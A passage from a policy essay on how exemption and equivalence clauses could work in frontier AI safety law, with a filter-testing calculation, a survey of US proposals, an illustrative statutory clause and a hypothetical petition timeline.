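An equivalence variance, like OSHA's permanent variance, would let a developer use another method that protects at least as well as the required one. Because it doesn't lower protection, it can be more generous than a hardship exemption. ACUS advises agencies to consider waivers of this kind when the applicant's conduct would achieve the rule's purpose.

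The case for equivalence is especially strong in AI. Buhl and colleagues warn that fixed rules may become outdated, entrench poor practice and leave developers with no incentive to do better. They think frontier AI probably meets the conditions that favour flexible safety cases: experts can't confidently specify the right rules, developers know more than regulators, and the few companies involved have the resources for the extra work.

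Equivalence is hard to judge even when the result is measurable. Suppose a rule requires a particular filter against misuse. In a test, 20 of 2,000 attacks (1%) get past the filter, and 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) get past the developer's new method. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the new method being about 0.8 percentage points better to 0.4 points worse. If the law allowed a method to be up to 0.2 points worse, the developer would need roughly 4,300 attacks on each method to show that its method qualified, assuming the same failure rates. Real attackers also adapt, so success against a fixed set of attacks is weaker evidence than these calculations imply.

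A substitute can also weaken protections that the developer hasn't changed. If two independent filters each miss 10% of attacks, about 1% get past both. If the developer replaces one with a filter built on the same AI model as the other, the two may miss the same attacks, and as many as 10% could get through. The authority therefore has to test the whole system as well as the replacement.

Under the EU Code, a substitute security measure is judged against the objective of the measure it replaces, so a developer can't make up for worse protection against its own staff with better protection against hackers.

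A provider can also use other means of compliance for whole chapters of the Code. According to the European Commission (2025), xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The Commission has had little time to show how strictly it will judge such claims, since its enforcement powers were due to begin only in August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

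Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Reviewers have to use judgement, so they may pass a poor case or favour a particular company. An authority could reduce that risk by requiring the developer to run the old and new methods side by side for a month or two before dropping the old one.

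### What current proposals say about flexibility

The main American proposals discuss minimum standards and how to update them, but say little about what happens to a developer that cannot comply. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation goes furthest on standards but has no hardship clause, so a developer that couldn't meet a standard would presumably have to stop. The regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

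Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, also wants a federal agency with broad power to make rules. He praises the June House draft for letting the Commerce Department regulate the "minimum quality" of safety frameworks and model reports. He does not discuss variances, but rulemaking could remove the need for some of them, because an agency can correct a bad rule for everyone.

Anthropic's June framework leaves more to developers. It would require a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", without listing the measures. Its proposed duties include no waiver, but wording this general makes one less necessary. The framework would also limit the agency's rulemaking power with safeguards against overbroad discretion. When Anthropic explained how it would comply with California's SB 53, it praised the law for leaving developers flexibility in how they implement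 safety measures.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes building a federal framework on state laws, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls "reverse federalism". A federal law that closely copied SB 53 would also let developers rewrite their own commitments.

By September, OpenAI had gone further and called for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that these rules would require alignment evaluations before deployment, to check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A developer could easily claim that this requirement is technically impracticable if the evaluations prove inconclusive, but the requests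 The Next Web lists do not include an exemption.

One reason for the silence may be that lawmakers have so far enacted few demanding duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Developers rarely need exemptions from laws that require what they already do.

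### An illustrative clause

The following wording is an illustration and does not come from any bill. The numbers in it are debatable.

1. A developer may ask the Authority to excuse it from a specific safety requirement. The Authority may not waive incident reporting, truthful disclosure, examiners' access, emergency orders or the minimum protections listed in this Act.
2. The developer must prove that no available method meets the requirement, or that the extra cost is more than ten times the harm the measure would prevent. Its finances, its product's value and its rivals' weaker safeguards do not count.
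3. The Authority must refuse a cost claim if the measure would substantially reduce a catastrophic risk. It must presume this if the model has crossed a danger threshold that the measure addresses, unless the developer proves otherwise by clear and convincing evidence.
4. If no method is available, the developer must reduce the same risk in other ways. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it may not use the model.
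5. A request does not suspend the requirement. The developer may not release a new model that needs the exemption before the decision. It may keep an existing model in use under interim safeguards that the Authority approves. If any part of the request fails, penalties for that part run from the filing date.
6. A verifier chosen at random must report within 30 days, and the Authority must decide within 60 days of filing. If it does not, the developer may appeal as if it had lost.
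7. An exemption covers one model. It ends after six months, or earlier if that model becomes materially more capable. The Authority may renew it once, on new evidence.
8. The Authority must publish its reasons, the safeguards and the end date. It may withhold only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and must describe what it withholds.
9. A developer may replace a required method with one that it proves protects at least as well against the same danger. Approval ends if the model or the danger changes materially.
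10. The developer, a state attorney general or a competitor that complies may appeal within 14 days. The court must rule within 45 days, and the decision stays in force meanwhile.

Clause 4 is stricter than an ordinary exemption because a developer that proves compliance impossible may still have to stop using the model. Without this clause, the most dangerous models could be the easiest to exempt, since their safeguards are often the hardest to build.

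### One petition from filing to expiry

Larkspur, a hypothetical developer, has deployed a model that has crossed a danger threshold for cyberattacks. From 1 March 2027, it may run the model only on servers with chips that keep the weights encrypted during use. Larkspur says suppliers cannot deliver enough chips and the upgrade would cost the $300 million shown in the earlier table.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
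|---|---|
| 1 March | The duty begins and Larkspur files its request. It postpones a new model planned for April. |
| 5 March | The Authority approves interim safeguards: fewer copies of the weights, and vetted staff only. |
| 31 March | The verifier reports that chips are available for 70% of the servers. It puts the extra cost at $120 million. |
| 30 April | The Authority refuses the cost claim and exempts the other 30% of the servers until 30 October. Larkspur must take those servers off the internet. |
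| 12 May | A competitor that has already bought the chips appeals. |
| 20 May | Larkspur finishes fitting the 70% and releases its new model on those servers only. |
| 26 June | The court upholds the exemption. |
| 4 October | Larkspur fits the last chips. |
| 30 October | The exemption expires. |

Larkspur's cost claim fails even on its own estimate that the chips would prevent $20 million of harm, because their $120 million cost is only six times that amount. The claim would also have failed under clause 3, because the model had crossed the threshold and Larkspur had no strong evidence that the chips were useless.

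Larkspur owes penalties from 1 March to 20 May for the servers it could have fitted with the chips. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaching its transparency duties, and at that rate the 80 days would cost Larkspur $80 million. The penalty gives the next developer a reason to order chips early and to ask for relief only where it needs it. The servers that Larkspur couldn't fit went without the chips for about seven months, but they had other protections throughout.

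Sixty days is not unusually fast. In *The Frontier Scenario*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional account of its blueprint in operation, a developer gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally. Government evaluators then have 30 days to test it and may extend that period only for cause. Morgan Plummer, who wrote the scenario, says that a "gate without a timetable is an indefinite hold".

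### Will companies capture it, or will it stop useful models?

Opponents of any exemption can argue that even a narrow clause would soon excuse everyone. Frontier developers are few, rich and in regular contact with officials. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses them of backsliding on their own safety commitments over the past year, and a company that weakens its own commitments will probably ask the government for looser rules too. The EPA's treatment of small refineries shows how generous officials can become. On this view, a developer that truly can't comply should ask Congress to change the law.

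But leaving out the clause wouldn't prevent exemptions. As ACUS notes, agencies can also decline to act after a firm has broken a rule. An agency that quietly did this for a developer would be granting an exemption with no verifier, published reasons or end date. A formal clause is better, provided the law also requires the agency to report violations it has chosen not to pursue. However the clause is worded, a captured authority could still accept every claim that a part is unavailable. If legislators doubt the authority's independence, they should remove the cost ground first, because outsiders can check claims about cost less easily than claims about availability.

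Developers can object that a strict clause would keep useful models from the public. A 60-day wait for the model discussed earlier, which has $5 billion of benefits a year, could lose about $820 million of those benefits. That is a large loss if the requirement turns out to be pointless. The equivalence route and the decision deadline reduce the problem but don't remove it. The loss is easier to accept for a model that has crossed a danger threshold than for one that hasn't, so a legislature might reasonably let models below the threshold go on sale during the review.

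The objection that strict rules favour the richest firms also has some merit, since the model clause ignores a developer's finances. Nair's *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* argues that OpenAI's preferred rules would protect established companies, although they would exempt startups. The threshold for coverage probably matters more to companies near it than any hardship clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover developers that have used 10^26 operations to train a model and spend $100 million a year on training. Anthropic's framework sets a lower computing threshold but also requires $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The $50 million facility in the earlier example would cost the smallest developer covered by the first proposal half its yearly training budget, but would take only 5% of a $1 billion research budget.

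Excusing the smaller company would leave its model easier to steal, and a thief could do just as much damage with it. A government that wanted more competition could instead build a secure facility and rent space in it to smaller developers.
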